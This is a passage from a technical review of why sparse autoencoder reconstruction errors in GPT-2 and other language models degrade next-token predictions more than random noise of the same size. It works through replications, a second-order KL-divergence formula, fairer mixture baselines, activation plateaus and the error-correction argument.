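Logan Riggs made the first attempt in a comment under Gurnee's post, testing SAEs on the MLP and attention outputs of the first two layers of GPT-2 small and the smaller Pythia-70M. Riggs matched the random perturbations to the SAE reconstructions by cosine similarity instead of distance. The result for the attention output of GPT-2's layer 0 differed from Gurnee's, with a KL divergence of apparently about 2.6 nats for the random perturbation and 0.46 for the SAE.

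Riggs thought both results were probably correct. The SAE in the replication was less accurate than Gurnee's, so the matching random perturbation was larger, and this layer turned out to be unusually sensitive to large perturbations. Riggs suggested that SAE errors might do less damage than random errors when the reconstruction is poor and more when it is good. If that is right, the ratio of SAE damage to random damage depends on how accurate the SAE is, and comparing this ratio between SAEs of different quality could be misleading.

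Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) summarised Gurnee's study and reported a related experiment by Jack Lindsey. Using an SAE on the residual stream of a four-layer model, Lindsey switched off or doubled individual latents and compared the rise in loss with that from other perturbations of the same size. The preliminary results supported the idea that latent directions have an unusually strong influence on the output. Lindsey saw this as a point in the SAE's favour, since it suggests that the directions matter in the model's computation. Gurnee's result is less encouraging because the SAE's errors had the unusually strong influence in that study.

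Lee and Heimersheim (2024) did the one full rerun in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They used the same model, the same amount of text and Bloom's SAEs, and confirmed that the reconstructions change the predictions significantly more than isotropic random points at the same distance. They also tested SAEs from another group with several values of L0, and random substitution again produced a much smaller average KL divergence, so the gap isn't specific to Bloom's training run. The gap mostly closed, though not equally at every layer, when they replaced isotropic noise with perturbations that resemble differences between activations.

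SAE reconstructions look fairly normal in a different kind of experiment. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved an activation step by step towards a target and recorded where the model's output changed fastest. This happened after an average of 41.1 steps when the target was another real activation, 41.5 when it was the SAE's reconstruction of that activation, and 52.5 when it was random. But the steps cover a long path towards a different activation, so this test is much less sensitive to small errors than Gurnee's.

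There is little evidence on whether this finding holds for newer models and SAE designs. Engels and colleagues studied the errors of JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and Karvonen measured how much ReLU and TopK SAEs raise the loss of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Neither study's main experiments include random errors of the same size, so they can't show whether SAE errors do more damage than random ones. The 2.2 to 4.5 range comes from GPT-2 small and SAEs with an L1 penalty, and it may not hold for Gemma or Llama.

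Research on model compression has made a similar comparison across a wider range of models. Quantisation saves memory by rounding each number to one of a few permitted values, which introduces an error, much as an SAE does. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) quantises the residual stream at a single block in 12 models and compares the error with perturbations of exactly the same size. In one test of induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text, the score was 0.001 after rounding to 3 bits and 0.681 after adding Gaussian noise of the same size.

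However, in another of the paper's experiments, on Llama 3.2 3B, Gaussian noise did more damage to factual recall than the real quantisation error. The model's perplexity differed by only 0.1 between the two, but the noise made it fail more than twice as many of the factual questions that it could otherwise answer.

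## Why errors of the same size can change predictions by different amounts

Squared error depends only on how far a reconstruction lies from the original activation. The damage to the model's predictions also depends on the direction of the error, because the later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. For small errors, a single formula describes this effect, and it is compatible with the competing explanations for why SAE errors do more damage than random ones.

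### From a small error to a KL divergence

Let $e = \text{SAE}(x) - x$ be the vector that patching adds to the activation. It changes the logits from $z$ to $z + \delta$, where $\delta$ has one entry per token. Putting the softmax formula into the definition of the KL divergence gives an exact result:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \ln\Big(\sum_i p_i \exp(\delta_i)\Big) - \sum_i p_i\,\delta_i$$

If every $\delta_i$ is the same, the two terms cancel, as they should, since adding the same number to all logits leaves the probabilities alone. For small $\delta$, expanding the exponential and the logarithm to second order leaves

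$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,\delta_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i\,\delta_i\Big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)\,\delta$$

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. An error therefore changes the predictions more when it moves the logits of plausible tokens further relative to one another. The right-hand side is the same expression in matrix form, where $\text{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $pp^\top$ has $p_i p_j$ in row $i$, column $j$.

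The remaining step is to get from $e$ to $\delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. Its entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the rate at which the logit of token $i$ rises as coordinate $j$ of the activation increases, once the change has passed through all the remaining layers. In GPT-2 small, $J$ has 50,257 rows and 768 columns. For a small error $\delta \approx Je$, and therefore

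$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top G\,e, \qquad G = J^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this result and uses it to choose directions for steering a model. The formula does not include the curvature of the later layers, meaning their second derivatives, because that curvature only affects the KL divergence from third order onward. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains that the KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its slope there, which multiplies the curvature term, is zero.

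$G$ is different for every token, partly because $p$ is. Suppose only two next tokens are plausible and an error shifts their logits relative to each other by 0.1. The KL divergence is about 0.00125 nats if the model gave each token 50%, which is 25 times the roughly 0.00005 nats if it gave one of them 99%. This affects SAE errors and random errors alike, so it can explain why the damage varies between tokens, but not why SAE errors do more damage than random ones.

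### The average over random directions and the worst case

For an activation with $d$ dimensions, there are $d$ perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_d$ (the eigenvectors of $G$) along which the formula splits into separate terms:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i\,(u_i^\top e)^2 \qquad\text{while}\qquad \|e\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (u_i^\top e)^2$$

Each eigenvalue $g_i$ of $G$ is zero or positive and measures how sensitive the predictions are to movement along $u_i$. The squared error sums the same components with equal weights.

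Now take isotropic noise of length $\varepsilon$. No direction is special, so each of the $d$ squared components has the same average, and they must sum to $\varepsilon^2$. Each one is therefore $\varepsilon^2/d$ on average, and

$$\text{average } D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2d}\sum_i g_i = \frac{\varepsilon^2\,\text{tr}(G)}{2d}$$

where $\text{tr}(G)$, the trace, is the sum of the sensitivities. The largest possible value for an error of the same length is $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 g_{\max}$, when the whole error points along the most sensitive direction. The worst case is thus $d\,g_{\max}/\text{tr}(G)$ times the isotropic average. If the model were equally sensitive to every direction, this ratio would be 1 and squared error would be a perfect guide to small changes in the predictions.

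Gurnee's first hypothesis about the KL gap came with an example that fits this formula. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the real activations occupy 500, and the other 500 don't affect the model's predictions. If the sensitivity is $g$ in each of the 500 occupied dimensions, then $\text{tr}(G) = 500g$, and isotropic noise produces an average KL divergence of $\varepsilon^2 \cdot 500g/2000 = \varepsilon^2 g/4$. An error confined to the 500 sensitive dimensions produces $\varepsilon^2 g/2$, twice as much, because on average half of the random error's squared length is in dimensions that don't affect the predictions.

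If a model is equally sensitive to each dimension in a fraction $s$ of its dimensions and ignores the rest, an error confined to that fraction raises KL divergence $1/s$ times as much as isotropic noise of the same size. For ratios of 2.2 and 4.5, the ends of Gurnee's range, $s$ would have to be about 45% and 22%, or 349 and 171 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Gurnee's example, meant only as an illustration, splits the dimensions evenly, so it can't produce a ratio above 2.

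But if there are few enough sensitive dimensions, the error doesn't have to be confined to them. The ratio is the share of the squared error in those dimensions, divided by $s$.

| Dimensions that the model is sensitive to | Share of isotropic noise in them | Share of SAE error needed for a ratio of 2.2 | Share needed for a ratio of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 45% | 45% | 100% | Impossible |
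| 22% | 22% | 49% | 100% |
| 3.7% | 3.7% | 8% | 17% |

The last row is closest to what researchers have measured. Wang and colleagues computed $G$ exactly in GPT-2 small for 100 contexts at each of four layers. They summarised the sensitivities as an effective rank, which would be 768 if all directions mattered equally and 1 if only one mattered. The median was 18 at layer 3, 29 at layer 6 (3.7% of the dimensions), 117 at layer 9 and 131 at layer 11. They also report a second measure, the participation rank. The largest sensitivity, $g_{\max}$, is at least $\text{tr}(G)$ divided by this rank, so an error along the most sensitive direction produces over 20 times the isotropic average KL divergence at layer 9 and over 100 times at layer 3.

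However, these contexts were unusual because Wang and colleagues only used positions where the model's three most probable next tokens were all forms of verbs on their lists and had a combined probability of at least 70%. With so few plausible tokens, the prediction can change in only a few ways, so the sensitivity probably looks more concentrated than it would on ordinary text.

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) found strong concentration on more varied text too. They measured the participation rank in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using continuations of 304 open-ended prompts. The medians ranged from 23 to 47 directions, or about 0.7% to 1.2% of the residual stream's dimensions, and were lowest in the early layers.

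A ratio of 2.2 to 4.5 is fairly mild compared with a worst case of 20 or 100. If GPT-2's sensitivity at layer 6 is as concentrated as Wang and colleagues' figures suggest, more than 80% of an SAE's squared error could lie in directions that barely affect the model's predictions, and the SAE would still look 4.5 times as bad as random noise.

Directions taken from real activations also tend to be more sensitive than random ones. Shafran and Geva subtracted a model's average activation on neutral texts from its average on texts that express some concept. They measured the "capacity" of each resulting direction $v$ by adding up $\sqrt{v^\top G v}$ over the current and later positions. For steps of equal length, these directions had 90% more capacity than random ones. If the advantage is similar at each position, they produce about $1.9^2 \approx 3.6$ times the KL divergence. This is within Gurnee's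 range, with no SAE involved, but the match may be a coincidence because the models and layers are different.

The ratio measures how much of an SAE's error falls in sensitive directions, but it doesn't identify the cause of the extra damage. The ratio could be high because reconstructions stay in the part of the space that real activations occupy, which would be fairly harmless, or because the SAE leaves out information that the model uses.

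### Layer normalisation and changes of length

Gurnee found that shortening an activation to the length of its reconstruction had almost no effect on GPT-2's predictions. In terms of $G$, the model is hardly sensitive to the direction of $x$ itself, because of layer normalisation. Before each attention or MLP layer, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the residual stream vector's coordinates from every coordinate and divides by their standard deviation. Shortening the vector shrinks the coordinates and their standard deviation in the same proportion, so the layer's input stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

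The effect isn't exactly zero, though. As Wang and colleagues point out, normalisation applies only to the copy that a layer reads, while the original continues along the residual stream. If a patch replaces $x$ with $0.9x$, the next layer still computes the same output $y$, and the sum becomes $0.9x + y$. The next normalisation gives the same result for this as for $x + y/0.9$, so the patch makes the new layer's contribution 11% larger relative to everything that came before. Changing the length would have no effect only if the patch came after the last block, where nothing more is added before the final normalisation.

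This insensitivity to length can't explain the KL gap and, if anything, narrows it. Isotropic noise puts on average 1/768 of its squared length, or 0.13%, along $x$. If a reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with $x$ and the length that minimises squared error, about 10% of its squared error lies along $x$, where it does almost no harm. So the remaining 90% must be even more damaging than the overall ratio suggests.

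### Errors at many positions

When researchers patch every position of a text, errors at several positions affect the same logits, and for small errors the logit changes add up. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes that two errors cause in the logits at the same position. The KL divergence is half the variance of their sum:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(a + b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(b) + \text{Cov}(a, b)$$

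Independent random errors have zero covariance on average, so their contributions to the KL divergence add. If an SAE repeats the same error from position to position, the covariance may be positive. In the extreme case, 32 identical changes produce $32^2 = 1{,}024$ times as much KL divergence as one of them, whereas 32 independent ones produce 32 times as much. The covariance can also be negative, if one error offsets another.

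An error at an earlier position can change a prediction more than an error at the position of the prediction itself. Shafran and Geva gave a model a short text in which box A is blue and box B is green, and asked it for the colour of box A. They estimated how much a small step in a "green" direction would change the probability of answering "green". The model's output was over three times as sensitive to such a step at the last position as at earlier ones. Yet the step had 3.2 times as much effect on the probability of "green" at the earlier word "green", seven positions back, as at the last position, because there it changed the logits in a way that favoured "green" over other tokens.

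Errors that add up across positions are probably only part of the story, since the KL gap remained when Gurnee patched a single position.

### Why residual-stream SAEs raise the loss more

The formula also helps explain the Gemma 3 result mentioned earlier. McDougall and colleagues found a similar FVU at all three sites but a consistently higher delta loss for residual-stream SAEs. They trained these SAEs on squared error and sparsity, and briefly fine-tuned only a few on KL divergence as well. The earlier Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 showed the same pattern.

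Lieberum and colleagues offer a conjecture to explain the earlier result. A residual-stream SAE replaces the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, and a single attention or MLP layer typically contributes a small fraction of that sum. Even a large error in one layer's output is therefore a small error in the stream.

In these models, the SAE for an MLP reconstructs the vector that the model adds to the residual stream. An error $e$ in that vector is also an error $e$ in the stream just after the MLP, where the residual-stream SAE sits. Errors from both SAEs then pass through the same later layers, so $G$ in the formula is the same for both, and any difference in how much they change the predictions must come from $e$.

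FVU doesn't show the difference in size because it divides the squared error by the variance at each site. Suppose the MLP output has 5% of the variance of the residual stream (an invented figure) and both SAEs have an FVU of 0.2. The squared error of the residual-stream SAE is then 20 times as large as that of the MLP-output SAE. If the two errors were spread over the sensitive directions in the same way, the residual-stream SAE's KL divergence would also be 20 times as large.

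The Gemma result shows that reconstructions with equal FVUs can have very different effects on the loss, but their errors probably weren't the same size. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of error direction than it may seem. Gurnee's comparison does hold error size fixed.

### Where the approximation fails

The formula holds for small errors, but SAE errors aren't always small. Bloom's layer 6 SAE for GPT-2 leaves 6% of the variance unexplained, so its typical error is about $\sqrt{0.06} \approx 24\%$ of the typical distance between an activation and the mean. For the Gemma Scope SAE with an FVU of 0.25, the figure is 50%.

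One source of inaccuracy is the softmax. As the logits change, so do the probabilities, and with them the weights in the variance. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) gives the exact version, which follows the logits in a straight line from their old values to their new ones:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 (1-t)\;\delta^\top\big(\text{diag}(p(t)) - p(t)\,p(t)^\top\big)\,\delta\;dt$$

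Here $p(t)$ is the distribution a fraction $t$ of the way along. The quadratic formula keeps $p(t)$ fixed at its starting value. Take three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, whose probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%:

| Change | Quadratic formula | Exact KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Third logit rises by 0.3 | 0.0037 | 0.0040 |
| Third logit rises by 3 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| First logit rises by 3 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

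For large changes, the formula's estimate can be too low or too high. It is too low when an unlikely token becomes likely, because that token had little weight at the start.

The other source is the network between the activation and the logits. A large error can change which tokens an attention head attends to or which neurons are active, and then $J$ at the original activation no longer describes how the error affects the logits. Wang and colleagues derive a distance within which the formula is guaranteed to be accurate, but the guarantee covers the worst case and the distance is tiny. In their tests on small synthetic models, the typical step was 82 to 1,183 times that distance. The steering directions they computed from $G$ were still nearly optimal, though this doesn't show that the predicted KL values were right.

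Shafran and Geva pushed activations along 64 isotropic directions at 14 strengths, from 0.3 to 128, and found that the predicted KL divergence closely tracked the observed one. This is good support for using the formula on random substitution, but weaker support for using it on SAE errors. Isotropic noise puts most of its length into directions that barely affect the model, so an SAE error of the same length may change the logits much more.

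If the quadratic formula held for both SAE errors and random errors, doubling the length of both would quadruple both KL divergences and leave their ratio unchanged. Riggs suggested that SAE errors do more damage than random ones when the reconstruction is good and less when it is poor. If so, either the direction of the error changes with the quality of the SAE or some of the errors are too large for the formula to hold. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by scaling a single SAE's error up and down without changing its direction, and comparing it with random errors of the same length. The result may also depend on the original activation, since some researchers argue that real activations sit in unusually flat regions, where small errors in any direction have little effect.

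## The view that the comparison with random noise was unfair

If small errors in most directions hardly affect a model's predictions, isotropic noise changes those predictions unusually little. SAE errors could then look bad compared with isotropic noise but not by any other standard. Some readers raised this objection in the comments under *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, and Gurnee had already listed it as a possible explanation.

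The objection has two versions. The isotropy argument is that most of the length of a random noise vector lies in directions the model barely uses, so any error that resembles real activations will do more damage than noise. If so, SAE errors are about as harmful as one should expect. The error-correction argument is that a model computing with many overlapping features should filter out random noise but respond strongly to errors along its own features. In that case, a large KL gap may even be a sign that the SAE has found the right directions.

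### Noise shaped like real activations

A language model's activations vary much more along some directions than along others. Let $\Sigma$ be their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. Suppose we replace isotropic noise with noise of the same typical length $\varepsilon$ that is spread over the directions in the same proportions as the activations. In terms of the sensitivity matrix $G$ from the quadratic formula, the average KL divergences are roughly

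$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{tr}(G)}{d}\ \text{ for isotropic noise}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{tr}(G\Sigma)}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}\ \text{ for activation-shaped noise.}$$

The first is a plain average of the model's sensitivity over all directions. The second weights that average by variance, so it is larger if the model is more sensitive to the directions in which its activations vary most. Suppose 10 of 100 dimensions hold half of the variance and half of the total sensitivity. Isotropic noise puts 10% of its squared length into those dimensions, while activation-shaped noise puts 50% there. The KL divergence from activation-shaped noise is then about 2.8 times as large, which is within Gurnee's range. But if variance and sensitivity were unrelated, the two averages would be equal and the isotropy argument would fail.

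### A flaw in the earlier baselines

Heimersheim and Mendel had already tried noise of this kind in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). They drew random activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moved the original activation $x$ towards them. They also moved $x$ towards real activations from unrelated texts.

Lee and Heimersheim noticed that this comparison isn't fair. The direction from $x$ to a target is the target minus $x$, so every step along it also removes some of the original activation. If the target is 80 units away, a step of 20 units leaves 75% of the original and adds 25% of the target. An SAE's error doesn't necessarily subtract the original in this way.

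These directions do a lot of damage even though GPT-2's predictions hardly change when its activation only gets shorter. Layer normalisation is probably part of the reason. It makes 75% of the original activation plus 25% of the target equivalent to the whole original plus 33% of the target, so the added activation has a larger effect than the length of the step suggests.

Lee and Heimersheim's alternative is a mixture baseline, which moves $x$ along the difference between two other activations. They compared five kinds of direction:

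| Perturbation | Direction | Subtracts the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | Any direction, all equally likely | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | Random activation minus $x$ | Yes |
| Real difference | Another real activation minus $x$ | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | One random activation minus another | No |
| Real mixture | One other real activation minus another | No |

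The random activations in the second and fourth rows have the mean and covariance of real ones. Lee and Heimersheim justify the mixtures with the linear representation hypothesis. If an activation is a fixed offset plus a sum of features with sizes $f_i$ and directions $d_i$, then

$$x_1 - x_2 \approx \sum_i \big[f_i(x_1) - f_i(x_2)\big]\,d_i$$

The offset cancels, leaving a combination of feature directions. About half of the terms will be negative. This is a weakness of the baseline, because a negative term gives a feature absent from the original activation a value below zero, which may not correspond to anything the model represents.

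In most of their experiments, Lee and Heimersheim perturbed the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before layer 6, at every position. They increased the length of each perturbation from 0 to 101 units. Two real activations at this layer are about 82 units apart on average. The typical error of Bloom's layer 6 SAE is about 14 units long, as estimated from the variance the SAE leaves unexplained.

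Both kinds of difference direction changed the predictions more than the corresponding mixture, as expected if much of their effect came from subtracting the original. Real and covariance-matched mixtures were almost equally damaging, and the covariance-matched mixture had more effect than isotropic noise. A rerun on 15 million tokens gave the same results.

The two mixtures gave nearly the same results, which suggests that matching the mean and covariance of the activations accounts, on average, for most of the extra harm a typical activation difference does compared with isotropic noise. So a researcher who wants a better control than random substitution needs only the covariance matrix.

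### SAE errors against the new baselines

Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's comparison with the mixtures added. The mixtures generally produced an average KL divergence closer to the SAE reconstruction's than isotropic noise did. At layer 6, SAEs with different values of L0 had nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched mixture. This is good evidence for the isotropy argument, and the isotropy of the noise probably accounts for much of the KL gap in GPT-2.

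But the match varied considerably from layer to layer, and Lee and Heimersheim leave the reason open. The mixture might be a poor baseline at some depths, or the SAEs might make worse errors at some layers than at others. The difference matters a lot for judging SAEs, but we can't tell from layer averages which explanation is right. For individual perturbations, mixtures still tended to do more damage than isotropic noise, but the pattern was less clear.

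Later papers tend to leave out the variation between layers. Engels and colleagues say that the effect disappears when the baseline is a difference between two activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* says that the errors are not pathologically large against more realistic baselines. Lee and Heimersheim's own abstract makes a claim about as strong. A more careful summary would be that the gap mostly closed on average in one small model, and closed almost completely at the layer Lee and Heimersheim studied most.

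Their experiments also include the test proposed at the end of the last section, which lengthens an SAE's error without changing its direction. For SAEs trained in the ordinary way, the KL divergence stayed close to that of the covariance-matched mixture as the error grew, and the mixture did more damage than isotropic noise. So there is no sign at layer 6 of the reversal that Riggs's suggestion would imply for longer errors. But Riggs's unusual result came from the attention output of layer 0, which may behave differently.

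The isotropy argument doesn't easily explain why errors of the same length changed the predictions more when they came from sparser SAEs. If SAE errors were ordinary samples of activation-shaped noise, there would be no obvious reason for their direction to become more harmful as L0 falls. Forcing an SAE to use fewer latents seems to change the kind of error it makes as well as the size.

### Why a good dictionary might produce harmful errors

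The error-correction argument starts from the interference between overlapping features in superposition. A model that passed this interference on from layer to layer could end up with more noise than signal. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, who developed a mathematical theory of computation in superposition in 2024, argue that a model computing in superposition has to suppress the interference. Later layers can do this with a threshold, by measuring how far the activation extends along each feature direction and treating small values as zero.

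Isotropic noise would mostly fall below such a threshold. In 768 dimensions, random noise of length 14 typically extends about $14/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.5$ units along any particular direction. If an SAE has 50 active latents pointing in perpendicular directions that match the model's features, but gets their sizes wrong, an error of length 14 spread evenly over those directions would be $14/\sqrt{50} \approx 2$ units along each. With a threshold of 1, the later layers would remove nearly all of the random noise and none of the SAE's error.

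A commenter under Gurnee's post who had helped to develop such a theory concluded that the KL gap was tentative evidence in favour of SAEs. If the decoder directions are right, small errors in the latents' sizes change the activation along the directions to which the model is most responsive. The commenter was less sure what to expect when the directions are also imperfect, which is the realistic case because an SAE learns its encoder and decoder together.

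The commenter also proposed a test that slightly changes the sizes of an SAE's active latents, without switching any on or off, and compares the result with the same reconstruction plus random noise of equal length. If the latents match the model's features, changing their sizes should do more damage than the noise. The test should also include a mixture baseline, because latents that merely point in high-variance directions would also do more damage than isotropic noise.

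Gurnee replied that the explanation must be more complicated. If SAE errors affect sensitive features and random errors don't, the SAE's KL divergence should always be far above the random values, and the random values should hardly vary. But Gurnee had found many individual reconstructions with a KL divergence close to the random average, and many others far above it.

I think would be too quick to treat this as a refutation.

 

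A threshold would produce some variation, because on tokens where an SAE gets every latent nearly right, its errors would be too small to exceed it. But once a threshold is added, the argument can fit almost any pattern of damage, so the KL gap alone is weak evidence for it and support from other experiments is needed.

### Activation plateaus

One prediction is that the output stays nearly constant when researchers push a real activation a short way in a random direction. Heimersheim and Mendel call such a flat region an activation plateau. They ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 10 tokens and perturbed the residual stream early in the model, at the last position only. In one version, they rotated the activation while keeping its length constant. For real activations, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random point with the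 mean and covariance of real activations, it began to rise immediately.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found similar regions in larger models. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, they moved activations gradually from one prompt's value to another's. Randomly initialised models had no stable regions. In trained models, the boundaries between regions became sharper with more training and larger model size. The regions were also surprisingly large, as moving between two prompts typically crossed one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of gates inside the model changed sign along the way.

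Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced where the flatness comes from in GPT-2 Large. They took pairs of texts that differ only in their last token and gradually moved the activation from one text's value to the other's. For some pairs, the output hardly changed at first (the plateau) and then switched abruptly, while for others it changed steadily. The plateaus became flatter with each layer between the perturbation and the measurement. Holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference, but holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus. A version of the model without layer normalisation had almost identical plateaus, so normalisation isn't necessary for them.

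Plateaus make isotropic noise look like an even weaker control, but they don't establish that the model corrects interference between features. A model that predicts text well should give similar predictions for similar activations whether or not it uses superposition. Measuring plateaus with KL divergence can also exaggerate them, because KL divergence grows with the square of the error when errors are small, so its curve always starts out flat. Giglemiani and colleagues got a step-like KL curve even when they perturbed the activation right before the unembedding, where no layers remain to correct the error. They therefore relied mainly on the distance between final-layer activations, and still found plateaus around real activations.

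### Whether SAE latents are sensitive directions

If the error-correction argument is right, plateaus should also be shorter along feature directions, because a concentrated change crosses the threshold sooner. Heimersheim and Mendel had no list of true features, so they used directions towards other real activations instead. The output did change sooner along these than along directions towards covariance-matched random activations.

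In September 2024, they added a note to their report saying they were less confident in this result, because the baseline problem that Lee and Heimersheim had found might largely explain it. With mixtures, which don't subtract the original activation, the advantage of real activations over random ones almost disappeared. The evidence for plateaus doesn't depend on this comparison.

Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested SAE latents directly by switching off or doubling individual latents. Lindsey found that they have an unusually strong effect on the output, but acknowledged that isotropic noise is arguably a weak baseline, because latents learn to reconstruct activations and so probably point in the more important dimensions anyway. Lindsey therefore added a stronger control.

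Switching a latent off did much more damage than doubling it, although the two changes have the same length and lie along the same line. The quadratic formula gives the same KL divergence for an error and its opposite, so these changes must be too large for the formula to be accurate. A threshold would explain the asymmetry fairly naturally, since setting a feature to zero takes it below the threshold, while doubling it leaves it above. This suggests that an SAE error that removes a feature may be worse than an error of equal length that exaggerates one.

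Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along latents that were not active in the text. Every SAE's latents had more effect than isotropic noise. Against the covariance-matched mixture, the result depended on the type of SAE and its L0, with latents from sparser SAEs having more effect. The mixture spreads its length over perhaps a couple of hundred features, so a true feature should easily beat it, but many latents didn't clearly do so.

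More recent work on larger models is less favorable to SAEs. *Finding features in transformers*, which reports preliminary results on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, compares SAE latents with contrastive directions. A contrastive direction is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of matched prompts, such as 30 sentences in English and the same 30 in Mandarin. The researchers rotated activations on new prompts along each kind of direction and measured the change near the end of the model. Contrastive directions had a strong effect at much smaller angles than differences between random activations did. SAE latents behaved like the random differences in most cases, whether the researchers chose latents active on the prompt, latents active on the opposite set, or latents at random. Measuring KL divergence instead gave similar results.

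The researchers take this as evidence that SAEs have not found the features the model computes with. If they are right, the error-correction argument counts against SAEs rather than in their favor, because a good dictionary should contain directions to which the model is more sensitive than it is to an ordinary difference between activations.

The comparison may favour the contrastive directions. Moving an English activation towards Mandarin subtracts what English activations have in common, so it partly removes the original activation, much as the difference directions that Lee and Heimersheim criticised do. The random differences don't remove the original activation in this way. An SAE might also split "Mandarin" across several latents, each with a weaker effect alone.

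*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* includes a control that is closer to the theory. Across six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, single contrastive directions for concepts such as languages, sentiment and verb tenses had a stronger effect than mixtures of such directions. This supports the idea that models respond more to concentrated changes along features, but it doesn't show that SAE errors are changes of this kind.

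### Activations built from latents

If any sparse sum of true features counts as normal input, researchers should be able to build artificial activations from SAE latents that behave like real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 small at layer 1. Their simpler method replaces each active latent in a real activation with another that is active about equally often, and keeps the original activation strengths. A more structured method also tries to preserve the angle between each latent and the most strongly active one.

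In the stepwise test described earlier, the output changed fastest after an average of 41.1 steps for real targets, 43.5 for targets from the structured method, 49.6 for targets from the simpler method, and 52.5 for covariance-matched random points. The structured activations look fairly realistic on this test.

But part of the structured activations' advantage comes from distance. Activations made from randomly chosen latents lie further from the starting point, so the same number of steps covers a smaller share of the distance to them. When the researchers measured steps as a percentage of that distance, the fastest change came at 55.7% for the structured activations and 55.3% for those made from randomly chosen latents, compared with 51.7% for real targets and 64.9% for random points. Preserving the angles between latents therefore made little difference to the average on this measure.

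The artificial activations did badly on a second test, which measured how far the researchers could push an activation before the final-layer output moved by a set amount. Real activations could be pushed furthest. The structured ones could be pushed no further than random points, and those from the simpler method even less far. The plateau around a real activation seems to depend on which latents occur together and at what sizes, so adding up individually sensible latents can't reproduce it.

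SAE reconstructions of real activations did have plateaus around them. This helps the case for SAEs, because it suggests that reconstructions stay in the kind of region where real activations lie. A reconstruction could still land on a plateau with slightly wrong predictions. The experiment covers only one layer and the last position of 10-token prompts, so it doesn't show how reconstructions at layer 6 behave in longer texts.

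### The errors of end-to-end SAEs

End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output, generally produce reconstructions that lie far from the original activations but change the predictions little. When Lee and Heimersheim stretched these errors as well, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 units and then rose sharply. Unlike the errors of ordinary SAEs, these errors didn't behave like the mixture baseline.

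A large error in GPT-2's activations can therefore do little damage if it lies in the right directions. The sharp rise looks like the edge of a plateau. An error that is harmless at its original length can evidently become harmful when stretched, so the model isn't completely insensitive to these directions.

It is unclear whether a low KL divergence here counts in favour of the latents. Moving activations along individual latents changed the predictions less for end-to-end SAEs trained on the output alone than for ordinary SAEs with similar L0. Lee and Heimersheim had expected the opposite, because end-to-end training should favour latents that matter to the output. They suggest that the end-to-end latents are more isotropic, pointing in more varied directions than the activations do, and that this may be an undesirable side effect of the training. They also warn that comparing the two kinds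 of SAE at equal L0 may not be fair.

Under the error-correction argument, the small KL divergence of an end-to-end SAE could mean that its errors don't affect the model's features much, and the large KL divergence of an ordinary SAE could mean that its errors do. But treating a large KL gap as a mark of quality would then count against SAEs that preserve the predictions better. The size of the gap alone is weak evidence of which dictionary is better.

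### The damage that a fairer baseline leaves

A mixture is a more realistic perturbation than isotropic noise, but it is still harmful, because it adds some of the activation from one unrelated text and subtracts some from another. If an SAE's error does as much damage as this, the error is no longer unexplained, but it still seriously corrupts the model's state. Changing the baseline also does not change the measured damage.

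SAE errors also might not resemble typical activation differences. Training on squared error rewards an SAE most for reconstructing the directions with the most variance. If it does this well, its errors should be spread more evenly over the directions than the activations are. If the isotropy argument is right, the errors should then do an amount of damage between that of isotropic noise and that of a mixture. Lee and Heimersheim don't report how the errors are spread, so their close match at layer 6 could mean that the SAE makes ordinary errors, or that its errors do more damage than their spread would suggest.

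The isotropy argument also doesn't readily explain Gurnee's finding that tokens with a large KL gap at one layer tend to have a large gap at others. The gap compares SAE error with random noise at the same token, so a token's general sensitivity to noise should largely cancel out. Something about certain texts seems to make SAE errors particularly harmful.

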